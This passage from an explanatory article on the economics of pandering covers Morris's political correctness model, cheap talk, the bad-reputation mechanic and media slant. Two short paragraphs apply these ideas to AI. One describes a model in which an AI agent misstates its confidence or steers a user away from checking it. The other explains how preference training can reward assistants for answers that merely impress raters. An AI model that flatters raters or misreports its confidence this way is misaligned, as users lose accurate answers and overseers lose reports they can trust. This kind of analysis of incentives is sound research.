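# Pandering by advisers and news outlets that want to appear unbiased

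## Why an adviser wants to look unbiased, and what the audience can observe

In the economics of advice, an adviser panders when she reports what improves the audience's opinion of her even though her evidence points the other way. An adviser is anyone who reports information to someone who must decide or form a belief, such as a policy expert, a newspaper or an AI assistant. The audience is whoever receives the report and judges its source. It usually cannot inspect the adviser's evidence or motives, so it has to guess at both from what she says. An adviser who knows this has a reason to consider her reputation when she chooses what to say.

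The standard example comes from the economist Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), in which a social scientist advises a policy maker on affirmative action by race. She is not racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is an ill-conceived way of addressing racism. The policy maker is not racist either, and he thinks that she probably isn't, so he would act on a recommendation against the policy. But a racist would also recommend against it, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will think her more likely to be a racist. If she fears this enough, she will recommend affirmative action against her own judgement. A policy maker who understands her predicament then has little reason to believe a recommendation in favour, even from someone who means it, so the adviser's information is lost whether she supports the policy or opposes it.

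Morris also mentions a public figure who favoured the Clinton health plan but not government intervention in general, and a Cold War analyst who wanted better relations with Cuba without being soft on communism. A financial adviser may recommend an asset because it is good or because she has surplus stock to unload. In each case the audience suspects that the adviser leans one way whatever the evidence (her suspected bias), and her honest opinion happens to lean the same way.

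### Judging the claim and the source at once

Models of this problem share a setting. The state of the world is a fact that matters to the decision. In the simplest version it has two possible values, such as the policy being sound or ill-conceived. The audience starts with a prior belief, which is the probability it gives to each value before hearing anything. The adviser receives a signal, which is private evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong. She then makes a report, and the audience uses that one report to revise its beliefs about both the policy and her.

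The policy maker's prior belief about a policy is separate from the bias he suspects in an adviser, and the two can point in different directions. He may have no view on affirmative action and still have a definite idea of what a racist would say about it. An adviser who wants to distance herself from racists then knows which report to avoid, even though he has no opinion on the policy for her to flatter.

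Bayes' rule gives the size of both revisions. Suppose the policy maker thinks the policy is equally likely to be sound or ill-conceived, and that 80 of every 100 advisers like this one are unbiased. Unbiased advisers report their signal, which is right nine times in ten. The other 20 are racists, who always recommend against the policy. If half of these 100 advisers faced a sound policy and half an ill-conceived one, they would divide as follows.

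| Adviser and truth | Recommend against | Recommend in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, policy ill-conceived | 36 | 4 |
| Unbiased, policy sound | 4 | 36 |
| Biased, policy ill-conceived | 10 | 0 |
| Biased, policy sound | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Of the 60 advisers who recommend against, 40 are unbiased, so a recommendation against lowers the adviser's reputation from 80% to about 67%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability that she is unbiased by the chance that an unbiased adviser would make this report, then divides by the overall chance of hearing the report: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 2/3. A recommendation in favour raises her reputation to 100%, because no racist adviser in this example makes one.

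The same report changes the policy maker's view of the policy. After a recommendation against, he thinks it ill-conceived with probability 46/60, about 77%. If he had been certain that she was unbiased, the probability would have been 90%. She can influence which of the two revisions to her reputation she gets, but on average her reputation does not change. He hears a recommendation against 60% of the time and one in favour 40% of the time, so her expected reputation is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, the same as before the report.

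These figures depend on what the policy maker expects unbiased advisers to do. Suppose he believes that half of the unbiased advisers with evidence against the policy hide it and recommend in favour. Only 20 unbiased advisers then recommend against, alongside the same 20 racists, and the reputation of anyone who does so falls to 50%. Hiding by some unbiased advisers therefore makes honest advice against the policy more damaging to the reputations of the rest. The other 60 advisers, all unbiased, recommend in favour, but the policy is ill-conceived in 22 of those cases. A recommendation in favour now makes the policy maker only 63% sure that the policy is sound, down from 90%.

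Morris took the idea from *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, a 1994 essay by the economist Glenn Loury that describes this feedback without a formal model. In Loury's account, listeners ask "What type of person would say such a thing?" before they ask whether the argument is any good. Loury sets out the reasoning as a syllogism. The people most faithful to a community's values are usually also those who most want to stay in good standing with the others. The community excludes those who speak in ways that offend its values. So when someone does speak offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about him should think it more likely that he does not share the values. The penalty deters the faithful more than the rest, so offensive statements come mostly from people who really are unfaithful, which makes the suspicion reasonable.

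Loury sees some sense in that question. Listeners who cannot check a claim need some way to protect themselves from manipulation, and knowing a speaker's aims helps them decide how much weight to give him. The inference is weakest at its first premise, which is an empirical generalisation. Someone deeply attached to a community may speak up because of that attachment, and the inference fails where such people are common.

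Some punishments of speech do not depend on this inference. Loury's main example is Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, who had to resign in 1988 after a blunt speech about how ordinary Germans had seen Hitler's early successes. Hardly anyone thought Jenninger was a Nazi sympathiser, because he had long opposed Nazism and supported Israel. Loury concedes in a note that the case does not quite fit his theory, and suggests that some listeners wanted to punish Jenninger for sounding like a sympathiser so that real ones would not feel freer to speak. An adviser in that position could be punished even by an audience that does not doubt her motives.

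Three decades later, Loury's *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* (2026) restated the argument as a choice facing an adviser who has learned that a stigmatised conclusion is correct. Whether she says so depends on how likely careful argument is to persuade anyone, and on how much damage it would do if the audience took her for the wrong kind of person. Loury observes that scholars and journalists are used to being shown wrong and are more afraid of being classified as that kind of person.

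### Two reputations, and why an adviser cares about them

An adviser can have a reputation for being unbiased and a reputation for competence, which are easy to confuse because "trustworthy" covers both in everyday talk. The first is the probability the audience assigns to her having no agenda of her own, and the second is the probability it assigns to her having accurate information. The policy maker takes it for granted that the social scientist knows something, but is unsure whether she has an agenda. With a weather forecaster, the audience is usually more concerned about whether her information is accurate than about her motives. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, divide the theoretical literature along this line. They place Morris's model among those of speakers who want to seem unbiased or honest, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model of news outlets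 among those about expertise.

A report can raise an adviser's reputation for honesty while lowering its reputation for ability. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that states its confidence to a user who is unsure of its honesty and ability. The user then decides whether to hand over a task. If the agent admits to low confidence, she has some reason to think it is honest, because an agent that wanted her money would have claimed more confidence, but also some reason to think there are many tasks it can't do.

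In Morris's argument, an adviser can care about either reputation solely because it affects later decisions, though vanity or fear of ostracism would also be reason enough. Suppose the social scientist cares only about the policy maker's decisions, now and later, wants exactly what he wants, and will have useful information about many of the later decisions. If he comes to think she is a racist, he will discount her advice on those too. She therefore has a reason to protect her reputation so that he will listen to good advice in future, and that reason grows with the importance of the decisions she expects to advise on next.

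Other motives are more commercial. An investment adviser on a fixed fee wants the client to hire her again, a supervisor wants a raise, and a political adviser may have ambitions that a reputation for serving special interests would ruin. News outlets want readers and subscriptions. Arghal and colleagues give their AI agent a fee each time the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Advisers with these motives differ in how much they care about the decision itself. The social scientist loses something when the policy maker chooses badly, while the agent in *The Confidence Game* loses only future business.

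AI assistants are trained on ratings through preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the best-known form. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better and fit a reward model to predict them. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these judgements usually compare pairs of answers. Finally, developers score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine this with other methods, including training on problems whose answers a program can check, where no one's impression of the assistant matters. On other questions, the rater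 often cannot tell which answer is correct and judges partly by which one seems better informed or fairer. The assistant is then in something like the adviser's position, because its reward depends on the impression of someone with less information, although it need not want a good reputation for training to favour answers that earn one.

### What the audience gets to see

In these models, the audience never sees the adviser's signal. Morris restricts his argument to "soft" information, meaning an expert's tacit judgement, which she cannot show to anyone afterwards. The argument would not apply to a social scientist who could produce a dataset that settled the question, because the policy maker could then examine the evidence without considering her character.

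Audiences differ in what they learn later. In Morris's model, the truth becomes public after the decision, and the policy maker revises his opinion of the adviser based on both what she said and what was true. The user in *The Confidence Game* gets this later verification only if she delegates the task to the agent. If she does the task herself, she never finds out whether the agent would have failed, so an agent can avoid a damaging test by persuading her not to use it. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, a judge must pick the better informed of two speakers without learning the truth, and she can check their claims only against her own imperfect knowledge. Someone rating an AI assistant's answer on an unfamiliar subject is often in the same position as this judge.

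### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

An adviser can make any recommendation without direct penalty, and nobody can prove that it matches the adviser's evidence. Economists call such a report cheap talk. It affects what happens only through what the audience believes on hearing it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a small example to show why it can still be useful.

The firm Rayco wants to hire Sally for one of two jobs. One is demanding and suits someone of high ability, and the other is undemanding and suits someone of low ability. A mismatch is bad for both sides. Sally knows her ability, while Rayco thinks high and low equally likely. If Rayco believes whatever she says, she has no reason to lie, because a lie would put her in a job she would dislike. If she tells the truth, Rayco is right to believe her. Each side's conduct is the best reply to the other's, which is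 what "equilibrium" means, though an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) gives the full definition, which has three conditions: the sender cannot do better with another message, the receiver cannot do better with another action given his beliefs, and those beliefs follow from Bayes' rule for every message the sender uses.

If the demanding job instead paid better and Sally wanted it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim even when it was true. Cheap talk is informative only if what the speaker wants the listener to believe overlaps to some extent with the truth. Morris's social scientist wants the same policy decision as the policy maker, so in that respect she is like Sally in the first version. But she also cares what he thinks of her, and this leads her away from the truth.

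Even when Sally's and Rayco's interests align perfectly, there is a second equilibrium, in which talk carries no information. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever Sally says and gives her the undemanding job, which is its better choice when she is equally likely to have high or low ability. Sally then has no reason to prefer one message over another, and if her message is unrelated to her ability, Rayco loses nothing by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, though the adviser's words can be coherent as long as they don't vary with what she knows.

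Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, so finding one in a model of advice establishes very little. Farrell and Rabin are surely right that it is an absurd prediction for the first version of Sally's case, where two people share a language and neither has any reason to deceive the other. Morris asks whether his model also has an equilibrium in which the policy maker learns something from the report, and whether that equilibrium survives as the adviser comes to care more about what he thinks of her.

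## Theory: the honest adviser who fears being taken for biased

In Morris's model, an adviser helps a policy maker with two successive decisions. For each decision, the state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy maker wants to choose a number, his action, as close to the state as possible. In the affirmative action example, state 1 would mean that the policy is ill-conceived, and a higher action would be a deeper cut to it. The adviser receives a signal that matches the state with probability γ, strictly between one half and one, and then says 0 or 1. After the policy maker acts, the state becomes public and he revises his opinion of the adviser. The second decision has a new state and signal.

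The adviser is unbiased with probability λ, which is her reputation. In this model, an unbiased adviser wants exactly what the policy maker wants, while a biased one wants the highest action she can get, whatever her evidence. Morris calls these types "good" and "bad". He notes that the biased type can also be read as someone who shares the policy maker's aims but has been certain from the start that the state is 1, so the model covers dogmatists as well as lobbyists.

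The policy maker's loss from a decision is the squared distance between his action and the state, multiplied by a weight for how much that decision matters. Because the loss is squared, his best action is the probability he gives to state 1. If he is 70% sure of state 1, he chooses 0.7.

### Working backward from the last decision

The second decision is the adviser's last, so she has no reputation to protect. In the informative equilibrium the unbiased adviser reports her signal and the biased adviser always says 1. Only an unbiased adviser says 0, so on hearing 0 the policy maker knows that this was her signal and chooses 1 − γ, the probability that the signal is wrong. On hearing 1 he has to allow for bias, and by Bayes' rule he chooses (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ). If the signal is right 75% of the time, this action is 0.75 when he is certain that she is unbiased and 0.5, the same as with no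 advice, when he is certain that she is biased.

Both types therefore want to reach the second decision with a high reputation. The unbiased adviser wants the policy maker to make proper use of what she knows, and the biased adviser wants her recommendation to push him further. (If everyone expected babbling at the second decision, reputation would be worthless at the first. Morris assumes that they expect the informative equilibrium.)

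At the first decision, the biased adviser must say 1 more often than the unbiased one in any equilibrium where the advice is informative. If she didn't, saying 1 would raise the policy maker's action without harming her reputation, so she would always say it, contradicting that assumption. The policy maker therefore treats 1 as a sign of bias.

Morris proves (Proposition 1) that in every informative equilibrium, saying 0 raises the adviser's reputation and saying 1 lowers it, whichever state turns out to be true. Saying 1 hurts her reputation less if she is proved right than if she is proved wrong. An unbiased adviser with a signal of 0 always reports it, because honesty also helps her reputation. If her signal is 1, honesty hurts her reputation, but she still reports it at least some of the time.

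Only the suspected bias pushes the adviser towards reporting 0, since the two states are equally likely and the policy maker leans neither way. Reporting 0 would protect her reputation whether it matched his initial belief or contradicted it. A news outlet that wants to look accurate, by contrast, has a reason to slant its reports towards what its audience already believes.

### A worked case

Suppose that 80 out of 100 advisers are unbiased, so each starts with a reputation of 80%. Each adviser's signal is right 75% of the time. Unbiased advisers report their signals, and biased advisers always say 1. If the state is 1, 60 unbiased advisers and all 20 biased ones say 1, so the reputation of an adviser who says 1 falls to 60/80, or 75%. If the state is 0, 20 unbiased advisers get the wrong signal and say 1, as do the 20 biased ones, so her reputation falls to 50%. An adviser who says 0 must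 be unbiased, so her reputation rises to 100%.

Now suppose she is unbiased and her signal is 1. She thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.75, so she wants the action to be 0.75. Given her signal, the expected squared error of any other action is 0.1875 plus the square of its distance from 0.75. The 0.1875 is unavoidable because her signal may be wrong, so she only needs to compare the distances.

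If she says 1, the policy maker chooses 0.667, because 80 of the 100 advisers in state 1 and 40 in state 0 would say 1, which makes the probability of state 1 80/120. His choice misses 0.75 by 0.083, which adds 0.007 to the expected loss. If she says 0, he chooses 0.25, which misses 0.75 by 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the expected loss. Telling the truth therefore lowers the expected loss on the present decision by 0.243.

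The cost of the truth comes at the second decision, where a damaged reputation makes the policy maker discount a report of 1.

| Reputation entering the second decision | His action after hearing 1 | Distance from 0.75 | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 50% | 0.583 | 0.167 | 0.0278 |

If she says 1 now, by her estimate she has a 0.75 chance of ending up in the second row and a 0.25 chance of ending up in the third. The discount matters only if her next signal is also 1, which happens half the time. Her expected loss is therefore 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.0100 + 0.25 × 0.0278) = 0.0072.

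Since 0.243 divided by 0.0072 is about 34, the adviser tells the truth unless the later decision matters about 34 times as much to her as the present one. The figure is so high because the policy maker keeps listening to an adviser he thinks is 75% or even 50% likely to be unbiased, and she cares about her reputation here only because she wants him to listen.

The ratio depends on her initial reputation. If it were 50% instead of 80%, the same steps would give a ratio of about 12, and as her reputation approaches zero, the ratio falls towards 6. An adviser whom nearly everyone trusts has almost nothing to fear, because a single report of 1 barely changes her reputation. Fear of seeming biased should therefore distort advice most among advisers already suspected of bias.

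Whether an unbiased adviser is honest also depends on what a biased adviser would do. The biased adviser does best by always saying 1 as long as the later decision matters to her no more than about 2.8 times as much as the present one. If it matters ten times as much, a case that Morris plots, a biased adviser with a reputation of 80% says 1 against her evidence only about 29% of the time, because she wants to keep her reputation for the later decision. Saying 0 then no longer proves that an adviser is unbiased, so an unbiased adviser gains less by saying it. The ratio of the later decision's importance to the present one's at which she stops being honest therefore rises from 34 to about 95.

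On these numbers, the wish to be heard in future is a weak reason to lie. Concern for good policy could in principle be enough to make an adviser lie, but here the later decision would have to be far more important than the current one. Morris's two propositions hold for any motive that makes a better reputation worth more to the adviser, including fear of ostracism. A large enough penalty for a bad reputation would silence her even if no later decision were 34 times as important as the current one.

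### Why a stronger wish to look honest destroys information

Morris's Proposition 2 states that if the second decision matters enough relative to the first, babbling is the only equilibrium at the first. An adviser who is keen enough to prove her quality therefore can't do so through her first piece of advice. This seems odd at first because in many signalling models, someone who becomes keener to prove her quality does so by accepting a burden that others won't.

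The explanation is that an adviser's loss from lying depends on how many others are lying. Suppose the biased adviser thinks only of the present and always says 1, but the policy maker expects only some unbiased advisers with a signal of 1 to report it. With an accuracy of 75% and a reputation of 80%, the calculation changes as follows.

| Unbiased advisers with signal 1 who report it | Action after 1 | Action after 0 | Reputation after 1, if right | Reputation after 1, if wrong | Ratio at which honesty fails |
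|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 34 |
| Half | 0.63 | 0.42 | 60% | 33% | 7.5 |
| One in ten | 0.54 | 0.49 | 23% | 9% | 1.0 |

When some unbiased advisers falsely report 0, a report of 1 again does more damage to the reputations of the rest. A false 0 also does less harm to the decision, because the policy maker reacts less to either report. An adviser who was willing to accept damage to her reputation when her honesty moved the action by 0.42 has much less reason to accept greater damage to move it by 0.05.

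If the later decision matters more than 34 times as much as the present one, an unbiased adviser prefers to say 0 on every row of the table, and on any row that could be added between them. By Proposition 1, talk carries information only if she sometimes reports a signal of 1, so there is no informative equilibrium. Below 34, there can be more than one informative equilibrium. If the later decision matters 20 times as much, she is honest when the policy maker expects all unbiased advisers to be honest, and hides her signal when he expects half of them to hide theirs. Two communities with the same people and the same stakes could differ in how freely they talk because their members expect different things of each other.

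A biased adviser says 1 to raise the action. But once unbiased advisers say 0 most of the time, saying 1 does more damage to her reputation, and the policy maker hardly believes it. If she cares about the future, she then has no reason to say 1 more often than they do, so the reports no longer help show who is biased. Morris contrasts this with the case where the policy maker lets the adviser make the decision. A biased adviser dislikes a low action whatever anyone believes, so an unbiased adviser could distinguish herself by choosing an action so low that the biased adviser would refuse to copy it. She would keep her reputation, but the decision would be poor.

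Morris remarks that babbling is guaranteed only when the present decision is unimportant compared with what the adviser stands to lose. This offers some reassurance that reputational concerns do their harm where the harm matters least, but a decision can be grave for the public and still matter little to the adviser compared with her career.

It isn't clear that a longer relationship would help. An unbiased adviser who always told the truth would eventually earn a high reputation anyway, which removes some of the pressure to lie. But a patient adviser also sees little harm in telling a few early lies to earn that reputation sooner. Morris analyses a version with endlessly repeated decisions and finds no general answer, but he shows by example that there may be no informative equilibrium even when the unbiased adviser is extremely patient and the biased one extremely impatient.

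None of this shifts the policy maker's average decision. In the worked case he hears 1 with probability 0.6 and chooses 0.667, and he hears 0 with probability 0.4 and chooses 0.25. His average action is 0.5, the same as before he heard any advice, because he knows why advisers say what they say and discounts their reports accordingly. If every adviser said 0 regardless of her evidence, he would choose 0.5 every time. His average action would still be unbiased, but he would cut good policies as much as bad ones. This result requires a policy maker who understands the adviser's incentives. One who took politically correct advice at face value would choose too low an action.

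### Whether the audience should judge its advisers

Because advisers' concern for their reputation can make advice useless, the policy maker might do better to stop judging them. Morris compares his model with one in which the second decision is made by a different policy maker, who has the same aims but doesn't know what happened at the first. He finds that judging the adviser has three effects.

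The discipline effect is that a biased adviser moderates her advice to protect her reputation. In the example where the later decision matters ten times as much to her, the policy maker's expected loss on the first decision falls from 0.208 to 0.194. It would be 0.25 with no advice and 0.1875 with an adviser he knew to be unbiased. The sorting effect is that he learns something about whether his adviser is biased, so he can weigh her second report better. When a biased adviser always says 1, the sorting effect reduces his expected loss at the second decision from 0.2083 to 0.2058. The political correctness effect is that unbiased advisers may hide their evidence, which hurts the policy maker.

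When unbiased advisers tell the truth anyway, only discipline and sorting operate, so judging advisers can only help the policy maker. When reports on the first decision become babbling, he loses the advice and both of those benefits, because reports that carry no information cannot show him who is biased. Suppose the later decision matters 40 times as much as the first, which is enough to make the adviser in the worked case give up honesty. The policy maker then loses her advice on the first decision, which was worth 0.042, and the ability to judge her, which would have been worth 40 × 0.0025 = 0.1, more than twice as much, if she had stayed honest. He would have been better off if he had committed in advance to ignore what her first report implied about her, but it is hard to see how he could keep that promise once he had heard the report.

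### What changes when the assumptions change

The result depends heavily on the audience knowing which way a biased adviser would lean. In earlier models by Joel Sobel, and by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, the biased adviser wants the opposite of what the audience wants, whichever state is true, so she prefers a wrong decision to a high one. Neither report is suspicious in itself in those models, and Morris notes that an unbiased adviser can always tell the truth without harming her reputation.

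Morris reaches a similar result for two equally common biases in opposite directions. Suppose the adviser's reputation is still 80%, but 10 of every 100 advisers always say 1 and another 10 always say 0. Whichever report she makes, her reputation rises to 86% if she turns out to be right and falls to 67% if she turns out to be wrong. If her signal is 1, saying 1 gives her an expected reputation of 81% and saying 0 gives her 71%, so honesty is also the best way to look unbiased. This result depends on there being only two possible reports. With a wider range of states and signals, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle, as far as possible from both kinds of extremist, and the audience would lose information when the truth lies towards one end.

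An adviser who values truth for its own sake is also less likely to lie. In the main model, an adviser loses little by lying when nobody believes what advisers say. If she dislikes lying in itself, she always loses something by it, even when the policy maker ignores her. Morris concludes that unbiased advisers of this kind would be more likely to distinguish themselves from biased ones.

If the adviser's signal were always right, the policy maker could treat any report that turned out to be false as proof of bias, and every adviser who cared enough about the future would tell the truth. But honest advisers are sometimes wrong because their signals are fallible, so a false report does not prove bias. Later verification is therefore not enough to ensure honesty, since even an adviser who says 1 and is right loses reputation.

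Morris also rules out contracts, so the policy maker can't pay the adviser according to whether her advice proves correct or commit beforehand to a rule for acting on it, though he would generally want to. Morris thinks this assumption fits public debate best, where the speaker and the listener have no other dealings. He argues that it also fits politicians and policy experts, investors and financial advisers, and editors and referees, who typically don't make such arrangements. This is plausible for referees, but some financial advisers are paid for performance, and the model would describe them less well.

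### Evidence that the adviser can prove

An adviser can withhold evidence even when anyone could check it, so such evidence may not solve the problem. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) studies an adviser who may or may not have found evidence of this kind. She can show what she found or pretend to have found nothing, but she can't fabricate anything.

The effect of showing evidence on an adviser's reputation then depends on which type of adviser is more likely to have it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 advisers are unbiased and that 20% of them have looked into some awkward question and found an answer, compared with 60% of the biased advisers, who had more reason to look. If everyone shows what she found, 16 unbiased and 12 biased advisers come forward. The audience believes their evidence but takes the fact that they looked for it as a sign of bias. Coming forward therefore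 lowers the audience's estimate of the chance that an adviser is unbiased from 80% to 57%, and keeping quiet raises it to 89%.

In Orzach's first example, the audience chooses between two actions and by default takes the one that biased advisers dislike. Sometimes an adviser finds proof that the other action is right. She wants that action taken whether she is biased or not, and the audience would too if it saw the proof. But in a range of cases that Orzach identifies, nobody reveals the proof if biased advisers are more likely to find it and both types of adviser care enough about their reputations. When the audience can choose from a continuous range of actions, advisers suppress evidence that would move the action in the direction of the suspected bias, while unbiased advisers can still reveal evidence that would move it the other way.

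If unbiased advisers are more likely than biased ones to have evidence, the effect of reputation reverses, because an adviser who says she found nothing looks suspicious. In the equilibrium that is best for the audience, a strong enough concern for reputation then makes even biased advisers reveal all their evidence. If advisers offered tacit judgement instead of evidence, this difference between the types would hardly matter, since anyone can claim to have an informed opinion.

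As a remedy, Orzach proposes that the adviser commit to what she will disclose before she sees the results, much as some economists register in advance which outcomes a study will report. The audience can then treat any promise short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. When reputation matters enough, biased and unbiased advisers both promise full disclosure, and the audience learns everything they find. However, a researcher can rarely bind herself, so a journal or a funder would have to enforce the promise. And when advisers care little about reputation, commitment makes things worse, because a biased adviser can use it to choose the most persuasive selection of facts in advance.

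Orzach motivates the theory with surveys in which nearly two thirds of psychology professors said that scholars would be punished for mentioning some empirically supported conclusions. The surveys suggest that self-censorship of evidence is common, but professors might also keep quiet because they think a finding would do harm, or because colleagues would punish even someone whose motives they trusted for reporting it.

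### Offending on purpose

An unbiased adviser in Morris's model says 1, the politically incorrect message, only if her signal was 1. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida 2014; journal version 2015) constructs a case in which an unbiased expert says 1 purely for the sake of her reputation, even though she knows that the state is 0.

Their model has three decisions instead of Morris's two, and it adds a third type of expert, a compulsive truth-teller who always reports the state, whatever this does to her reputation. It also assumes that experts always know the state, which simplifies the calculations. The unbiased type is still strategic. She wants good decisions but will lie to protect her later influence. The audience therefore has reason to believe a truth-teller at every decision, but may have reason to distrust an unbiased expert until the last one, when she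 has nothing left to gain by lying.

Suppose that at the first decision every unbiased expert says 1, whatever the truth. If the state is 0, a biased expert can pass for an unbiased expert by saying 1 or for a truth-teller by saying 0. She prefers to pass for a truth-teller, because the audience will believe her at the second decision if it takes her for one, so she often says 0. Saying 1 therefore helps to show that an expert is not biased, which is what an unbiased expert wants. By saying 1, the unbiased expert loses influence at the second decision, where the audience expects strategic lying and learns nothing from her, but gains influence at the third, when the audience trusts her more.

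With only two decisions this cannot happen, even if truth-tellers exist. At the last decision an unbiased expert tells the truth, so the audience values her as much as a truth-teller, and a biased expert would benefit from being mistaken for either. If saying 1 in state 0 improved an expert's reputation, a biased expert would say it every time, because it would also raise the action. Saying it would then no longer improve anyone's reputation.

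Chen and Ishida prove that such an equilibrium can exist, under fairly special conditions. Truth-tellers must be common, and the last decision must matter a great deal to the unbiased expert. They also assume that the possible payoff in state 1 has no upper limit, so that the audience's trust can be extremely valuable. Their proof gives no reason to think that most provocative experts are posturing, but it does mean that a provocative opinion may be insincere even when the expert has no agenda. They also find that the practice can be good for the audience, if learning early who is biased improves a later and much more important decision enough to outweigh the earlier lies.

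### The mechanic who avoids replacing engines

In Morris's model, the policy maker must make a decision even if the advice is poor. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, consider an audience that can stop asking for advice. Wolitzky (2024) presents their argument in lecture form in *Reputation in Markets*. In their example, a mechanic serves one motorist after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see his past repairs but never learn whether the cars needed them.

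Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and staying away is worth 0. A bad mechanic replaces every engine, which is the right repair half the time, so hiring him is worth −0.5 on average. If good mechanics repair honestly, a customer should stay away once the probability that the mechanic is bad exceeds two thirds. Suppose this probability starts at 1%. An honest mechanic replaces only half the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven replacements in a row, the probability is 56% and the next customer still hires him. After eight, it is 72% and no later customer hires him.

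An honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row because all seven cars needed new ones, and the eighth car does too. If he replaces the engine, he gains 1 from doing the right thing but never works again. If he does a useless tune-up, he loses 2 but proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. If customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good, and each later customer is worth δ times as much to him as the one before, their business is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. He does better with the tune-up when −2 + δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 1, which means when δ is above three quarters.

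The eighth customer can work out that even an honest mechanic will now give him a tune-up whatever his car needs. That is worth −0.5 to him, so he stays away. The mechanic therefore loses his business after seven replacements instead of eight, which gives him the same reason to do a false tune-up on the seventh car, so the seventh customer stays away too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. As a result, nobody hires any mechanic, even though only one in a hundred is bad and an honest one would meet eight cars in a row that needed new engines only once in 256 times.

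Wolitzky proves the general version of this result for a sufficiently patient mechanic, provided that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that condition, customers may hire him occasionally, but both his gains and theirs shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. Patience does harm here because the mechanic can only look good by doing the wrong repair, whereas it usually helps reputation keep people honest.

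In Morris's model, the unbiased adviser's silence deprives the policy maker of some information, but the policy maker can do no worse than if he had never asked. The mechanic's customers can do worse by asking, so they leave. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) look for the general conditions behind the mechanic example in *When is Reputation Bad?*, and give optional participation as one of the key properties. The mechanic's customers also never find out whether a repair was right. If they did, an honest mechanic could build a good record by replacing only the engines that needed it.

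Mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation, can keep the market from collapsing if there are enough of them. With the payoffs above, customers always come if more than a third of mechanics are like this. A few don't help much, because the strategic mechanic still has a reason to do a false tune-up when customers are about to leave. According to Wolitzky's account of Ely and colleagues' result, when incorruptible and bad mechanics are both rare, the incorruptible ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to prevent the collapse.

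The losses arise partly because customers have short horizons. Each considers only whether the current repair is worth having, and nobody hires a doubtful mechanic to learn more about him for the benefit of later customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone involved has long-run objectives. However, *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* finds that reputational incentives can still be extremely strong in a lasting relationship where a principal decides how long to keep trying out an expert of unknown quality.

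Limiting how much of the past customers can see is a less promising cure. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* changes the mechanic's game so that customers see only his recent repairs. If they see many, the market still fails, partly because a run of engine replacements drives some customers away and their absence then deters others. If they see only a few, the mechanic has no reason to do false tune-ups, but the customers never learn enough to change their decisions. No length of memory in between lets customers learn something useful without giving the mechanic a reason to do the wrong repair.

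## Theory: the news outlet that slants toward its readers' beliefs to look accurate

Morris's adviser and the honest mechanic both fear being taken for someone with bad motives. A news outlet without that fear can still misreport what it knows, because readers may doubt its accuracy. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro model such an outlet in *Media Bias and Reputation*, a 2005 working paper that became a journal article in 2006.

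In their model, outlets want a reputation for accuracy, not for lack of bias. No outlet has an agenda, and readers know this, so outlets don't need to avoid looking biased. Their reports are still slanted, meaning that they systematically depart from the outlet's evidence toward what readers already believe.

If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will conclude that the paper probably has poor information or judged it badly. This inference is reasonable. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, so anyone with a firm belief about the truth should expect inaccurate sources to contradict that belief more often. A paper that wants to look accurate therefore has a reason to hold back a surprising story, even one it believes.

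In the model, the state of the world again has two possible values. Readers believe that one of them, the expected state, has a probability θ of at least one half. An outlet is high quality with probability λ, which is now its reputation for competence. A high-quality outlet learns the true state and reports it. Any other outlet is normal, which means it gets a signal that is right with probability π, and it can report either state. Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that π is greater than θ, so even a normal outlet's signal is strong enough to change a reader's mind.

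After acting on the report, readers learn the truth with probability μ and revise their opinion of the outlet. They have already paid for the report, so its content can affect only the outlet's future profits, which rise with its reputation.

In the model, an outlet slants by reporting the wrong state, but real outlets rarely need to say anything false to slant a story. After American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, Fox News opened its story by reporting that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. Al Jazeera opened by reporting that commanders had no proof of the death toll and that the only corpses at a hospital were those of civilians. Gentzkow and Shapiro treat such stories as reports of different states because each gives readers a different impression of what happened. In an extension of the model, an outlet has evidence of varying strength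 and reports the state its readers expect unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The more firmly readers hold their belief, the stronger that evidence must be.

### When readers never learn the truth

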